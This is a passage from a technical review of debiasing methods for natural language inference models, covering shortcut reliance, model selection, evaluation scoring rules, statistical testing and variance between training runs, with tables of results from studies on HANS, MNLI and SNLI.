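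Extra attempts can have a large effect. Suppose that debiasing has no effect on average, but that each setting shifts a model's accuracy on the target by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. If the development set always identified the best setting, the expected gain would be about 1.4 points with seven settings and 2.1 with 36. The actual advantage is smaller, because neighbouring settings usually give similar models and development sets don't always identify the best one, but it could still be as large as many of the gains in the table.

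The random-premise method of Belinkov and colleagues gives an extreme example of selecting a model version for a target dataset. The method replaces some premises with unrelated ones and trains an adversary to predict the original label. The version chosen for Add-one scored 83.5% on that dataset, a gain of 17.3 points, but only 34.6% on SNLI, about what a model gets by always choosing one label. It had lost nearly all its ability to do the task it was trained on, and may have scored well on Add-one by choosing that dataset's most common label nearly every time. Overall, the method improved accuracy on five datasets and lowered it on seven: SciTail, JOCI, MPE, DPR, both halves of MNLI and the SNLI hard subset.

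Liu and colleagues measured the effect of selection without debiasing. They trained BERT on MNLI and chose its settings on either MNLI's development set or each target's development set.

| Test set | Settings chosen on MNLI | Settings chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| SICK | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| SciTail | 66.1 | 67.3 |
| DNLI | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| ANLI | 27.7 | 28.0 |
| SNLI | 80.0 | 80.3 |

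Target-tuned selection gained 0.9 points on average. PoE gained an average of 0.8 points for SNLI-trained BERT, including the benefit of selection. The training and test sets differ, so the first figure can't be directly subtracted from the second, but gains of this size don't show that debiasing was responsible.

The 2020 benchmark used one configuration for all 14 datasets, selected on their combined development data. This is a stricter test, although it still uses labelled data from every target dataset.

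### Why MNLI-trained BERT did worse

Liu and colleagues found that debiasing lowered BERT's generalisation average in all six cases. Several differences between their experiments and those with SNLI could explain the contrasting results.

Liu and colleagues chose their settings on MNLI's own development set, where MNLI's shortcuts are useful. This favours models that keep the shortcuts, and debiasing gets none of the advantage that comes from choosing settings on the target data. This choice is probably one of the main reasons for the contrast, since that advantage is as large as many of the gains reported elsewhere.

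The SNLI studies mostly targeted hypothesis cues, whereas two of the six cases targeted word overlap. Overlap seems to transfer to other datasets much better than hypothesis cues do. In the 2020 benchmark, the random forest, whose features included measures of sentence similarity, scored 6.1 points above the most-frequent-label baseline on the 14 datasets, while the hypothesis-only classifier scored 1.3 points below it. Removing overlap may therefore remove a useful cue. This can't be the whole explanation, because PoE against hypothesis cues lowered the generalisation average by 1.3 points, nearly as much as PoE against overlap.

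Hypothesis cues reveal more labels in SNLI than in MNLI, so a model trained on SNLI has more bias to remove. But debiasing can also improve transfer from MNLI. DIIN trained on MNLI gained 7.6 points on JOCI, and PoE raised the accuracy of MNLI-trained models on WANLI by about 14 points. In *UNMASK* (2026), however, PoE barely changed the performance of MNLI-trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI.

BERT has less to gain than InferSent, which helps explain why the effects are small but not why they are negative, since SNLI-trained BERT improved on most datasets.

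The generalisation average leaves out SPR and FN+, the datasets on which InferSent gained most. It includes SciTail, which has only entailment and neutral pairs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues counted a prediction of "contradiction" on SciTail as neutral. Liu and colleagues appear to have counted it as wrong, which would explain why their ordinary InferSent scored only 24.7% on a two-label dataset. Under that rule, debiasing can change the score merely by changing how often the model predicts "contradiction" instead of "neutral".

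None of these studies varied only one factor at a time. A direct test would train the same BERT model on SNLI and on MNLI, remove the same shortcut from each, and choose the settings once without using any target data.

### Science and medicine

These studies share one specialist dataset, SciTail, and results on it depend heavily on the model. With SNLI as the training set, PoE raised BERT's accuracy from 67.6% to 71.4% in one experiment, using a hypothesis-only model, and from 69.7% to 74.1% in another, using TinyBERT. Both gains are larger than the 1.2 points that target-tuned selection added to ordinary BERT, and they are some of the better evidence that debiasing can help in a new domain. For InferSent, PoE and the single adversary at its original strength caused small losses, and 20 adversaries raised accuracy by only half a point.

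A gain on SciTail is weaker evidence about scientific reasoning, because SciTail's pairs differ from SNLI's in collection method and labels as well as subject, and the gain could come from any of these differences. None of the six transfer studies tested medical text. Under the shared-shortcut account, the first step would be to check whether the cues carry over, by running a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI or MNLI on a small labelled sample of the medical data. If its AUC is well above 0.5, debiasing against those cues is likely to reduce accuracy on the medical data unless it also improves the model's use of the premise.

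## How to measure the trade-off across a benchmark suite

Whether debiasing seems to help or harm a model depends partly on the test sets, the scoring rules and the number of training runs. A comparison that can reveal a trade-off has six steps:

1. Choose challenge sets that test different shortcuts, including some that the method does not target.
2. Add NLI datasets from other sources.
3. Decide in advance how to choose settings and checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and use the same rule for the ordinary and the debiased model.
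4. Decide how to score three-way answers on sets with two labels.
5. Train both models several times with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the training pairs.
6. Report the change on every set, with its uncertainty.

### Choosing challenge sets

A suite for testing overlap debiasing needs both HANS and low-overlap pairs, because the debiasing methods that Rajaee and colleagues tested helped only at full overlap. The hard subsets and the swapped pairs cover shortcuts that the method does not target. Other sets can test a targeted shortcut without appearing to. For example, the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava debiased against in *UNMASK* include negation, so they give accuracy on their negation groups less weight than accuracy on HANS.

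Scores on two evaluation sets can be closely correlated across ordinary models and still diverge under debiasing, so a strong correlation among ordinary models doesn't justify dropping one of the sets. Across the ten ordinary models that Liu and colleagues trained, the published scores on HANS and the MNLI hard subset have a correlation of 0.90, but across their six debiased models, the changes from the baseline on the same two sets have a correlation of −0.82.

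The changes on the two hard subsets, which both test hypothesis cues, correlate at 0.93, so one could more plausibly stand in for the other. However, six models are too few for precise estimates.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tried to remove the effect of general ability from such correlations. They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 pairs from SNLI or MNLI, and tested them on seven other datasets at several points during training. For each dataset *d*, they predicted the score from the model's in-distribution accuracy and kept the residual, the part that the prediction missed:

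*e_d* = score on *d* − predicted score on *d*.

The correlation between the residuals for two datasets shows whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one also does unexpectedly well on the other. These correlations showed no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations stronger.

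The scores vary in a similar way. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models differed by less than two points on MNLI itself, but the OPT model scored 74.7% on SciTail and 53.0% on ANLI, while the OLMo2 model scored 53.7% and 68.3%. Chance was 50% on every set in this experiment. Some models scored close to that on some sets, where the residuals are probably mostly noise. The correlations also describe ordinary training on very few examples, so they can't show which sets' scores would rise or fall together after debiasing.

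### Adding datasets from other sources

Many cues come from the way a dataset was written, so transfer datasets should differ in how they were made. The 14 datasets that Zhang and colleagues assembled include the two halves of MNLI, where workers wrote a hypothesis for each label. They also include datasets in which people judged sentence pairs, such as SICK and JOCI, and automatic conversions of other language tasks, such as SPR and FN+.

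High accuracy on such datasets doesn't guarantee that a model avoids shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that it does, working on question answering with models that select their answer from a given text. They used five popular models and several of their own, all trained on the SQuAD dataset.

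They ranked the models by accuracy on other datasets and, separately, by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that is close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they divided the SQuAD validation questions into those that a shortcut could solve and those that it couldn't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They also trained a new model on each dataset and measured how much the model relied on the same shortcuts.

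| Dataset | τ between accuracy ranking and shortcut ranking | Shortcut reliance of a model trained on it (relative drop, %) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

Three of the five outside datasets were slightly better than SQuAD at ranking the models, and two were much worse. Picking the most accurate model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean picking one that relies 23% more on shortcuts. The average ranking over all five datasets had a τ of 0.76, lower than that of TriviaQA alone, so using more datasets did not fully solve the problem.

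Štefánik and colleagues attribute the failures partly to shared shortcuts, because models trained on the outside datasets relied on the same shortcuts as models trained on SQuAD. This can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA produced one of the models most reliant on shortcuts, yet it was the best dataset for ranking models by that reliance. The study covers only five shortcuts, and it tests question answering rather than NLI. But shared shortcuts also occur in NLI, so a high average score on transfer datasets can't replace results on challenge sets.

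### A test that keeps the shortcuts

A low score on a challenge set can mean that a shortcut misled the model or that the sentences were unusual. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) instead made small changes to SNLI and MNLI pairs, leaving the shortcuts in place. They replaced a noun, verb or adjective that appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis, for example changing *girl* to *boy* in both. They kept a replacement only if a language model gave it at least as high a probability in context as the original word.

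The new pairs keep the original label, sentence structure and word overlap. They also keep many hypothesis cues, as shown by hypothesis-only classifiers scoring 57% on the SNLI versions and 51% on the MNLI versions.

Zgreabăn and colleagues counted an original pair as correct if the model was right on at least a chosen share of its variants, the threshold. If a model gets 13 of 20 variants right, the pair is correct at a threshold of 60% but not at 80%. Accuracy on individual variants was close to accuracy on the original pairs. However, accuracy by pair matched the original level only up to a threshold of about 50% for most models, and fell as the threshold rose further. They conclude that the models generalise poorly.

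The matching threshold measures inconsistency, so a threshold of 50% doesn't mean that models get half of the variants wrong. It can be this low without any overall loss of accuracy on the variants. Suppose a model is right on all variants of 70% of the pairs, half of the variants of another 20%, and none of the variants of the remaining 10%. Its accuracy on individual variants is 80%. If its accuracy on the original pairs is also 80%, the matching threshold is 50%, because accuracy by pair drops from 90% to 70% at that threshold.

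A useful test of debiasing would compare the ordinary and debiased models at the same high threshold. A larger drop for the debiased model would suggest that its answers had become less stable, even where the shortcuts still work. The researcher would need separate scores for each label, because 44% to 49% of MERGE's original pairs are entailed, compared with about a third of SNLI and MNLI. A debiased model that answers "entailment" less often could do worse on MERGE for that reason alone.

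### Fixing model selection

Tuning on target data can raise scores on transfer datasets and challenge sets by as much as debiasing does. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT ten times without debiasing. The average HANS score was 61.6% when they chose each run's checkpoint by its MNLI accuracy, and 64.3% when they chose it by accuracy on 80% of HANS and tested it on the other 20%. On the word-overlap stress test, the same change raised accuracy from 59.9% to 66.0%.

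MNLI accuracy predicts challenge-set scores poorly. Across the checkpoints of a training run, accuracies on SNLI and the two halves of MNLI had rank correlations above 0.95 with one another, but much lower correlations with accuracy on most challenge sets. Choosing models by MNLI accuracy still prevents a method from benefiting from access to the challenge set, although it favours weak debiasing.

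Another option is to choose one model using the combined development data of all the datasets, as in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues tried this with ordinary BERT, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on SciTail and changed by at most 0.6 points on the other datasets.

### Three-way answers on two-label sets

A model trained on MNLI gives probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction, but HANS and RTE have only entailment and non-entailment. Studies convert the model's predictions to two labels in different ways. Liu and colleagues take the most likely label and count neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Zhang and colleagues add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction and compare the sum with the probability of entailment.

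Suppose a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25. The first rule takes the most likely label, which is "entailment". The second adds the neutral and contradiction probabilities and gives "non-entailment", with a probability of 0.60. A probability just above one third can be enough for entailment under the first rule, but the second requires more than one half. A method that only makes a model less confident can therefore change its HANS score under the second rule. For example, confidence regularisation might lower a target for entailment from 0.70 to 0.37 and leave it the most likely label. The answer under the second rule would then change to "non-entailment".

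SciTail has entailment and neutral pairs but no contradictions, so evaluators must also choose how to treat the probability a model assigns to contradiction. For example, a model might give entailment 0.30, neutral 0.25 and contradiction 0.45.

| Treatment of contradiction on SciTail | Answer | If the label is entailment | If the label is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a separate answer | Contradiction | Wrong | Wrong |
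| Count it as neutral | Neutral | Wrong | Right |
| Ignore it and rescale the other two | Entailment (0.55) | Right | Wrong |

Liu and colleagues apparently used the first rule, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues the second, and Zhang and colleagues the third. The lexical-inference set raises the same problem, because it contains only entailment and contradiction. Liu and colleagues list no conversion for it, so they apparently always count a "neutral" prediction as wrong.

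Merging labels also hides some changes. If debiasing made a model answer "contradiction" instead of "neutral" on every non-entailed HANS pair, its score would stay the same. On the swapped pairs, a model can confuse entailment with neutral without penalty. A HANS total can also hide a shift away from entailment, as it did for PoE. Reporting accuracy for each correct label and the share of each predicted label shows these differences.

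### Sampling error and McNemar's test

A test set is a sample of possible sentence pairs, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent pairs, the standard error is

√[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ].

The standard error on the 371-pair MNLI hard subset is 2.3 points at an accuracy of 74%. It is 0.8 points on the SNLI hard subset and 0.4 on the swapped pairs, both of which are larger sets.

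Two models tested on the same pairs allow a more sensitive comparison, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the models disagree. If *b* pairs go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

When Liu and colleagues used PoE to reduce overlap bias, the score on the MNLI hard subset fell by 3.8 points, which means the model got 14 fewer pairs right. The scores don't show how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, so the counts below are hypothetical.

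| Hypothetical case | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few answers change | 30 | 16 | 14 | 4.26 | 0.04 |
| Many answers change | 60 | 46 | 14 | 1.85 | 0.17 |

The same net loss is significant at the 5% level in the first case but not in the second. The first result is borderline, since the exact version of the test gives p = 0.054, so a researcher should choose the version in advance. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 30%, so a researcher should use a stricter level or correct for multiple tests.

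McNemar's test compares two particular trained models. It can't show whether the same difference would appear if the researcher trained both of them again.

### Variation between training runs

On HANS, variation between training runs is often a larger problem than sampling error. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training pairs and the initial weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their HANS results differed greatly.

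| Part of HANS | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| – subject–object swaps only | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| – prepositional phrases only | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| – passives only | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, non-entailed | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

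A researcher who trained one ordinary and one debiased model could therefore see a large gain or loss on non-entailed overlap pairs even if debiasing had no effect. With *k* runs of each model and the same standard deviation SD for both, the standard error of the difference between their means is

SD · √(2 / *k*).

If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the difference between two models is 9.8 points with three runs of each and 5.4 with ten. Reducing it to 2 points would take 72 runs of each model. The overall HANS score is more stable because these pairs make up only a sixth of the set, but debiasing can make it less stable. In *UNMASK*, both versions of PoE had standard deviations above 4 points for BERT. If the baseline varied as much, three runs of each model would give a standard error of about 3.3 points.

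The average can also hide distinct groups of models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues (2022) that, among the same 100 models, those that did relatively well on the lexical-overlap pairs and those that failed were in separate low-loss regions of weight space. The average of a few runs could therefore depend heavily on how many came from each group, which is a reason to publish every run's score as well as the mean.

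### Why 30,000 HANS pairs give so little precision

Zhou and colleagues explain the instability by dividing the variance between runs into two parts. Let *C_i* be 1 if the model gets pair *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. For *N* pairs,

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σ_i Var(*C_i*) + (2/*N*²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(*C_i*, *C_j*).

The first part comes from individual answers that change between runs. The second comes from answers that change together, and it can stay large no matter how many similar pairs the set contains.

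For BERT, the standard deviation on MNLI was 0.24 points, compared with the 0.18 expected if answers to different pairs were independent. On HANS, it was 1.51 points, compared with an expected 0.10. The gap is larger on HANS because its pairs are built from templates, and a model that learns to handle one construction tends to get many pairs of that kind right at once. The HANS variance is about 230 times what independent answers would produce, as if the set held roughly 130 unrelated pairs instead of 30,000. More training runs or more varied sentences would help, but more pairs from the same templates would not solve the problem.

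The numerical stress test, another rule-based set, was even less stable, with a standard deviation of 3.76 points. The standard deviation was only 0.40 points on the SNLI hard subset, which contains natural sentences. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts of the variance separately.

On a small natural test set, runs can differ in score without differing much in quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that 1,000 BERT-base models trained on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, had test error rates with a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar pairs was only 0.21, so most of the differences between runs came from which pairs happened to be in the test set. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences in quality.

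### Different baselines for the same model

The HANS score of BERT with standard training ranges from 52.4% in *UNMASK* to 63.9% in Rajaee and colleagues' experiments. This 11.5-point gap is larger than the 7.2 points Liu and colleagues gained with PoE.

Random seeds probably don't explain the whole range. The 100 models that McCoy and colleagues trained averaged about 57% on HANS, and the ten that Zhou and colleagues trained averaged 61.6%. Averages over so many runs should be much closer if the runs differed only in their seeds. The length of training, the learning rate and the choice of checkpoint may all contribute, so a fair comparison keeps them the same for both models.

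### Averages that rise while most scores fall

When Liu and colleagues used PoE against overlap, the mean over their seven challenge sets rose from 75.1 to 75.4, although five of the seven scores fell. The gain on HANS raised the mean by 1.0 point, and the other six sets together lowered it by 0.7. The table summarizes each of their debiased models in four ways, using changes in points from the baseline.

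| Shortcut and method | Mean change, all seven sets | Mean change, untargeted sets | Worst change | Sets that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, reweighting | +0.1 | −0.8 | −3.3 | 4 |
| Overlap, PoE | +0.3 | −0.8 | −3.8 | 5 |
| Hypothesis, reweighting | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 2 |
| Hypothesis, PoE | 0.0 | +0.3 | −1.1 | 5 |
| Length, reweighting | −0.9 | −1.2 | −6.9 | 3 |
| Length, PoE | −0.3 | −0.4 | −4.3 | 3 |

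Reweighting against hypothesis cues ranks first on every measure, but the order of the others varies. PoE against overlap ranks second by the overall mean, fourth by the worst change and joint last by the number of sets whose scores fell. Its average gain becomes a loss when the targeted set is left out, so a paper that reports a mean should give the targeted and untargeted sets separately.

The measured gain also depends on the averaging method. HANS contains 47% of the pairs in the seven sets, so pooling the pairs instead of averaging the seven scores would raise the gain from 0.3 points to 3.4. MNLI counts twice among the 14 transfer datasets of Zhang and colleagues because each half has its own score.

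The worst change can reveal a loss that the mean hides, but it is sensitive to noise. Small or unstable sets are the most likely to produce an extreme value. Four of the six worst changes in the table are on HANS or the 371-pair subset, and the other two are below 2 points. Adding sets also makes a large fall on at least one set more likely, even if debiasing has no effect.

The number of sets whose scores fell is less sensitive to one extreme score, but it gives a 0.1-point drop the same weight as a 6.9-point drop. With only seven sets, it is also weak evidence, because at least five scores would fall 23% of the time if each were independently and equally likely to rise or fall.

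## Methods that aim to improve many test sets at once

Training against one shortcut may leave a model dependent on others, so some researchers have trained against several together. Liu and colleagues tried this with the bias-only models they had already built for word overlap, hypothesis cues and sentence length. Other researchers have tried to debias models without a list of shortcuts, or have changed the training data instead of the loss.

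### Combining three bias-only models

Let *b*¹, *b*² and *b*³ be the probabilities from the three bias-only models. Liu and colleagues combined them in three ways:

- With multiplied weights, each training pair has the weight (1 − *b*¹_y)(1 − *b*²_y)(1 − *b*³_y).
- With multiplied probabilities, the product of experts (PoE) includes all three models, so *p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*¹ + log *b*² + log *b*³).
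- In the ensemble, three BERT models answer together at test time, each debiased separately by reweighting against one shortcut.

The table gives the change from ordinary BERT-base in points.

| Test set | Baseline | Multiplied weights | Multiplied probabilities | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | 72.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| MNLI hard subset | 73.9 | −2.2 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| HANS | 63.8 | −9.2 | −2.3 | +8.7 |
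| Compositional set | 65.4 | 0.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Lexical inference | 85.6 | +1.2 | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Swapped pairs | 82.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | +0.4 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| Generalisation average | 58.0 | −0.9 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | +0.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 |

Multiplying the weights lowered HANS accuracy to 54.6%, and multiplying the probabilities lowered it to 61.5%, although targeting overlap alone had raised it to about 70%. The length model is partly responsible, since it lowered HANS accuracy when used alone. But if the effects of targeting the three shortcuts separately had added up, HANS accuracy would have risen by 0.4 points when the weights were multiplied and by 2.9 points when the probabilities were.

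Multiplying the weights from several bias-only models can leave few pairs with much influence. For example, an overlap model might give the correct label a probability of only 0.05 for a pair that contradicts the overlap shortcut. Reweighting against overlap alone gives this pair a weight of 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. If the hypothesis-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the length model gives it 0.40, the multiplied weight is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.60, or about 0.06. A pair keeps a large weight only if all three models give its correct label a low probability.

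A standard measure of how many examples a set of weights *w* leaves in effect is

effective number = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*².

In a batch of 32 pairs where 28 have a weight of 0.06 and four have a weight of 0.64, the effective number of pairs is about 10. Yet MNLI accuracy rose slightly, which would be surprising if the model simply had too little to learn from. The greater problem may be that pairs that contradict overlap but contain another cue lose nearly all their weight. These are among the pairs that would teach the model not to rely on overlap.

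Multiplying the probabilities can count the same evidence twice. A worker who writes a hypothesis by deleting words from the premise makes it both short and high in overlap, so the overlap and length models partly detect the same habit. Suppose each model assigns a probability of 0.60 to entailment and 0.20 to each of the other labels. Their normalised product gives entailment 0.82. If the true probability of entailment is 0.70, as in the earlier example of overcorrection, the main model learns to give it 0.21, instead of the 0.44 it would learn with only one of the two bias models. A single bias-only model that takes all the shortcuts as input can learn how they are related. *UNMASK* used this design, and its PoE models improved on both overlap and negation.

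The ensemble did much better, with 72.5% on HANS and a loss on only one of the seven challenge sets. On the swapped pairs, its three members scored between 81.3% and 82.0%, all below the baseline, but together they scored 84.5%. That gain probably comes from combining models whose errors differ rather than from debiasing. Liu and colleagues did not compare the ensemble with one made of three ordinary BERT models, which might also have beaten a single BERT model.

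The closest thing to a control is an ensemble of three ordinary RoBERTa-large models trained on more data. Compared with a single such model, the ensemble scored 0.2 points higher on MNLI but 2.1 lower on HANS and 1.9 lower on the MNLI hard subset. Ordinary ensembling therefore doesn't always help on HANS, though a much stronger model may have less to gain from ensembling than BERT-base. The ensemble also takes three times as much computation at test time.

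### Weak models in place of a list of shortcuts

All three combinations require the researcher to specify the shortcuts. The TinyBERT method in *Learning from others' mistakes* avoids this requirement, based on the theory that a very small model will mostly learn the easiest patterns in the data. TinyBERT has about 4 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million.

To find out what TinyBERT had learned, the researchers sorted 1,000 training pairs that it had confidently got wrong. It had answered "contradiction" for 46% of them, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation word, and "entailment" for 51%, mostly when the two sentences shared at least five words. These two patterns account for 86% of the errors. The researchers don't report how often the same features occur in pairs that TinyBERT got right, so the counts suggest but don't prove that the features caused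 the errors. They also noticed that TinyBERT often answered "contradiction" when the hypothesis contained a negative word such as *dull* or *boring*, a cue that a handmade list could easily miss.

Utama and colleagues (2020) developed a similar method at the same time. Its weak model is a full-sized BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI pairs. *Learning from others' mistakes* lists their results alongside its own.

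| Training of BERT | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| PoE with TinyBERT | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| PoE with TinyBERT, plus the ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |
| PoE with BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | 80.7 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| PoE with BERT trained on 2,000 pairs, annealed | 81.9 | 88.4 | 47.1 |

Annealing gradually flattens the weak model's probabilities during training, so the later stages resemble ordinary training. Like adding the ordinary loss, it recovers some accuracy on MNLI and the entailed HANS pairs but reduces the gain on the non-entailed ones.

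The method's results depend on how weak the weak model is. With a 41-million-parameter weak model in place of TinyBERT, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed HANS pairs, 3% on the entailed ones and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance. A weak model of that size has learned much of the task itself, so the main model overcorrects severely.

Researchers therefore have to test the result to choose a suitable size, but if they can't name the shortcut, they may not have a challenge set for it. MNLI accuracy can reveal a collapse as severe as this one, but it can't be used to find the best size because it falls as debiasing gets stronger. Using a weak model also doesn't guarantee improvement on every test set, as the mixed transfer results of SNLI-trained BERT showed.

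### Generating a training set with weaker shortcuts

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, built new versions of SNLI and MNLI without changing the NLI model or its loss. They first fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write a premise, then a label, then a matching hypothesis. Many of the first results were ungrammatical or had the wrong label. They therefore added a loss term to GPT-2's training that made each training hypothesis less likely after an incorrect label. They also removed generated pairs if a RoBERTa-large model trained on the original data had low confidence in their labels.

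They then measured how strongly simple features were associated with each label. The features were single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, word overlap, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. If *n* pairs have a feature and a share *q* of them have a given label, the strength of the association is

z = (*q* − 1/3) / √[ (1/3)(2/3) / *n* ].

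The one third is the share expected if the feature were unrelated to the label. If a word occurs in 900 pairs and 400 of them are contradictions, z is 7.1. If it occurs in nine pairs and four are contradictions, the share is the same but z is only 0.7, because chance could easily produce that share in so few pairs.

The filter adds pairs to the new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features with the highest z for each label in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any new pair that combines one of these features with that label. For example, if *no* has become a cue for contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions containing *no* but can still accept entailed and neutral pairs with it.

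At first, the filter would have removed about 85% of the pairs GPT-2 generated from SNLI, because the model had learned the shortcuts along with the task. Wu and colleagues therefore retrained it to lower the probability of the words that created these shortcuts.

The table shows results for two versions of MNLI, each about twice the size of the original. Both add filtered new pairs, but the first keeps all the original pairs while the second filters those too. The challenge sets are those of Liu and colleagues, except that the last score averages several stress tests. All scores are means over five runs of BERT-base.

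| Test set | Original MNLI | Original plus new pairs | Filtered original plus new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | 70.3 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| MNLI hard subset | 73.7 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| HANS | 53.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 |
| Compositional set | 64.8 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| Lexical inference | 85.5 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| Swapped pairs | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| Stress tests | 69.2 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| Mean of the seven | 71.2 | 74.3 | 75.4 |

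Both versions improved all seven scores, unlike any of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested. The second version raised the mean by 4.2 points, of which 1.9 came from HANS, and the other six scores rose by an average of 2.7 points. In a separate evaluation on HANS, it raised accuracy from 54.4% to 67.7%.

Accuracy on the larger hard subset of MNLI's matched test set rose from 75.9% to 78.6% with the first version and to 79.2% with the second. The first version also raised accuracy on the whole matched test set from 84.1% to 85.1%, while the second lowered it to 83.4%. Similarly, on SNLI, keeping the original pairs raised accuracy on the hard subset from 80.3% to 81.8% without lowering it on the full test set. Filtering the original pairs as well raised accuracy on the hard subset to 82.8% but lowered it on the full set by 2.4 points.

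The features that Wu and colleagues filtered, including overlap, length and individual words, cover most of the suite, so the gains are largely on targeted sets. The second version gained only 0.7 points on the swapped pairs and 0.1 on the stress tests. Some of the benefit may come from having twice as much data, or from RoBERTa-large, which selected the generated pairs that BERT trained on. Training on an equally large set of generated pairs without the shortcut filter would separate these effects. The main results don't include transfer datasets, so it is unclear whether the gains extend beyond the challenge sets.

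The new data can be combined with a debiasing loss. On the SNLI hard subset, PoE against hypothesis cues scored 82.9% with the original data and 84.5% with the filtered version, though accuracy on the full SNLI test set was 2.6 points lower. On HANS, PoE scored 63.4% with the original MNLI and 68.8% with the version that keeps the original pairs. These PoE results each come from a single run.

### Swapping and paraphrasing the training pairs

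Liu and colleagues tried simpler ways to double the MNLI training set. One method swapped the premise and hypothesis, which makes the wording in the two positions more alike and so weakens cues that normally occur only in the hypothesis. Only contradictions are sure to keep their label after the swap, so an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models relabelled the rest. The other methods changed only the hypothesis, either by replacing words with synonyms or a language model's suggestions, or by translating it into German and back to paraphrase it.

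| Change from ordinary BERT, in points | Text swap | Synonyms | Model's suggestions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | −0.5 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| MNLI hard subset | −1.1 | −1.9 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| HANS | −0.3 | −1.4 | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| Compositional set | +2.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Lexical inference | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Swapped pairs | +4.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
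| Stress tests | +3.0 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Mean of the seven | +1.2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Generalisation average | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Text swapping had the largest average gain, but much of it came from the swapped test pairs, which are the same kind of pair the method trains on. It did not improve either hard subset, although it should weaken hypothesis cues. The models that relabelled the swapped training pairs had been trained on all four large datasets described below, so their labels may have added information that MNLI alone doesn't provide.

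Paraphrasing gained slightly less but had almost no losses on the challenge sets. Its labels were also the most accurate. Human annotators agreed with about 93% of them in a small sample, compared with 84% for text swapping and 82% for synonym substitution. Wrong labels may explain why synonym substitution did worst.

All four methods slightly lowered the generalisation average. The seven challenge scores and the transfer scores can therefore move in opposite directions even when a method does not target a particular shortcut.

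### Merging datasets from different sources

Real pairs written in other ways seem to help more than rewritten ones. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on MNLI, then on larger mixtures that added SNLI, DNLI (other language tasks recast as NLI) and ANLI in turn. The final mixture has 1.35 million pairs.

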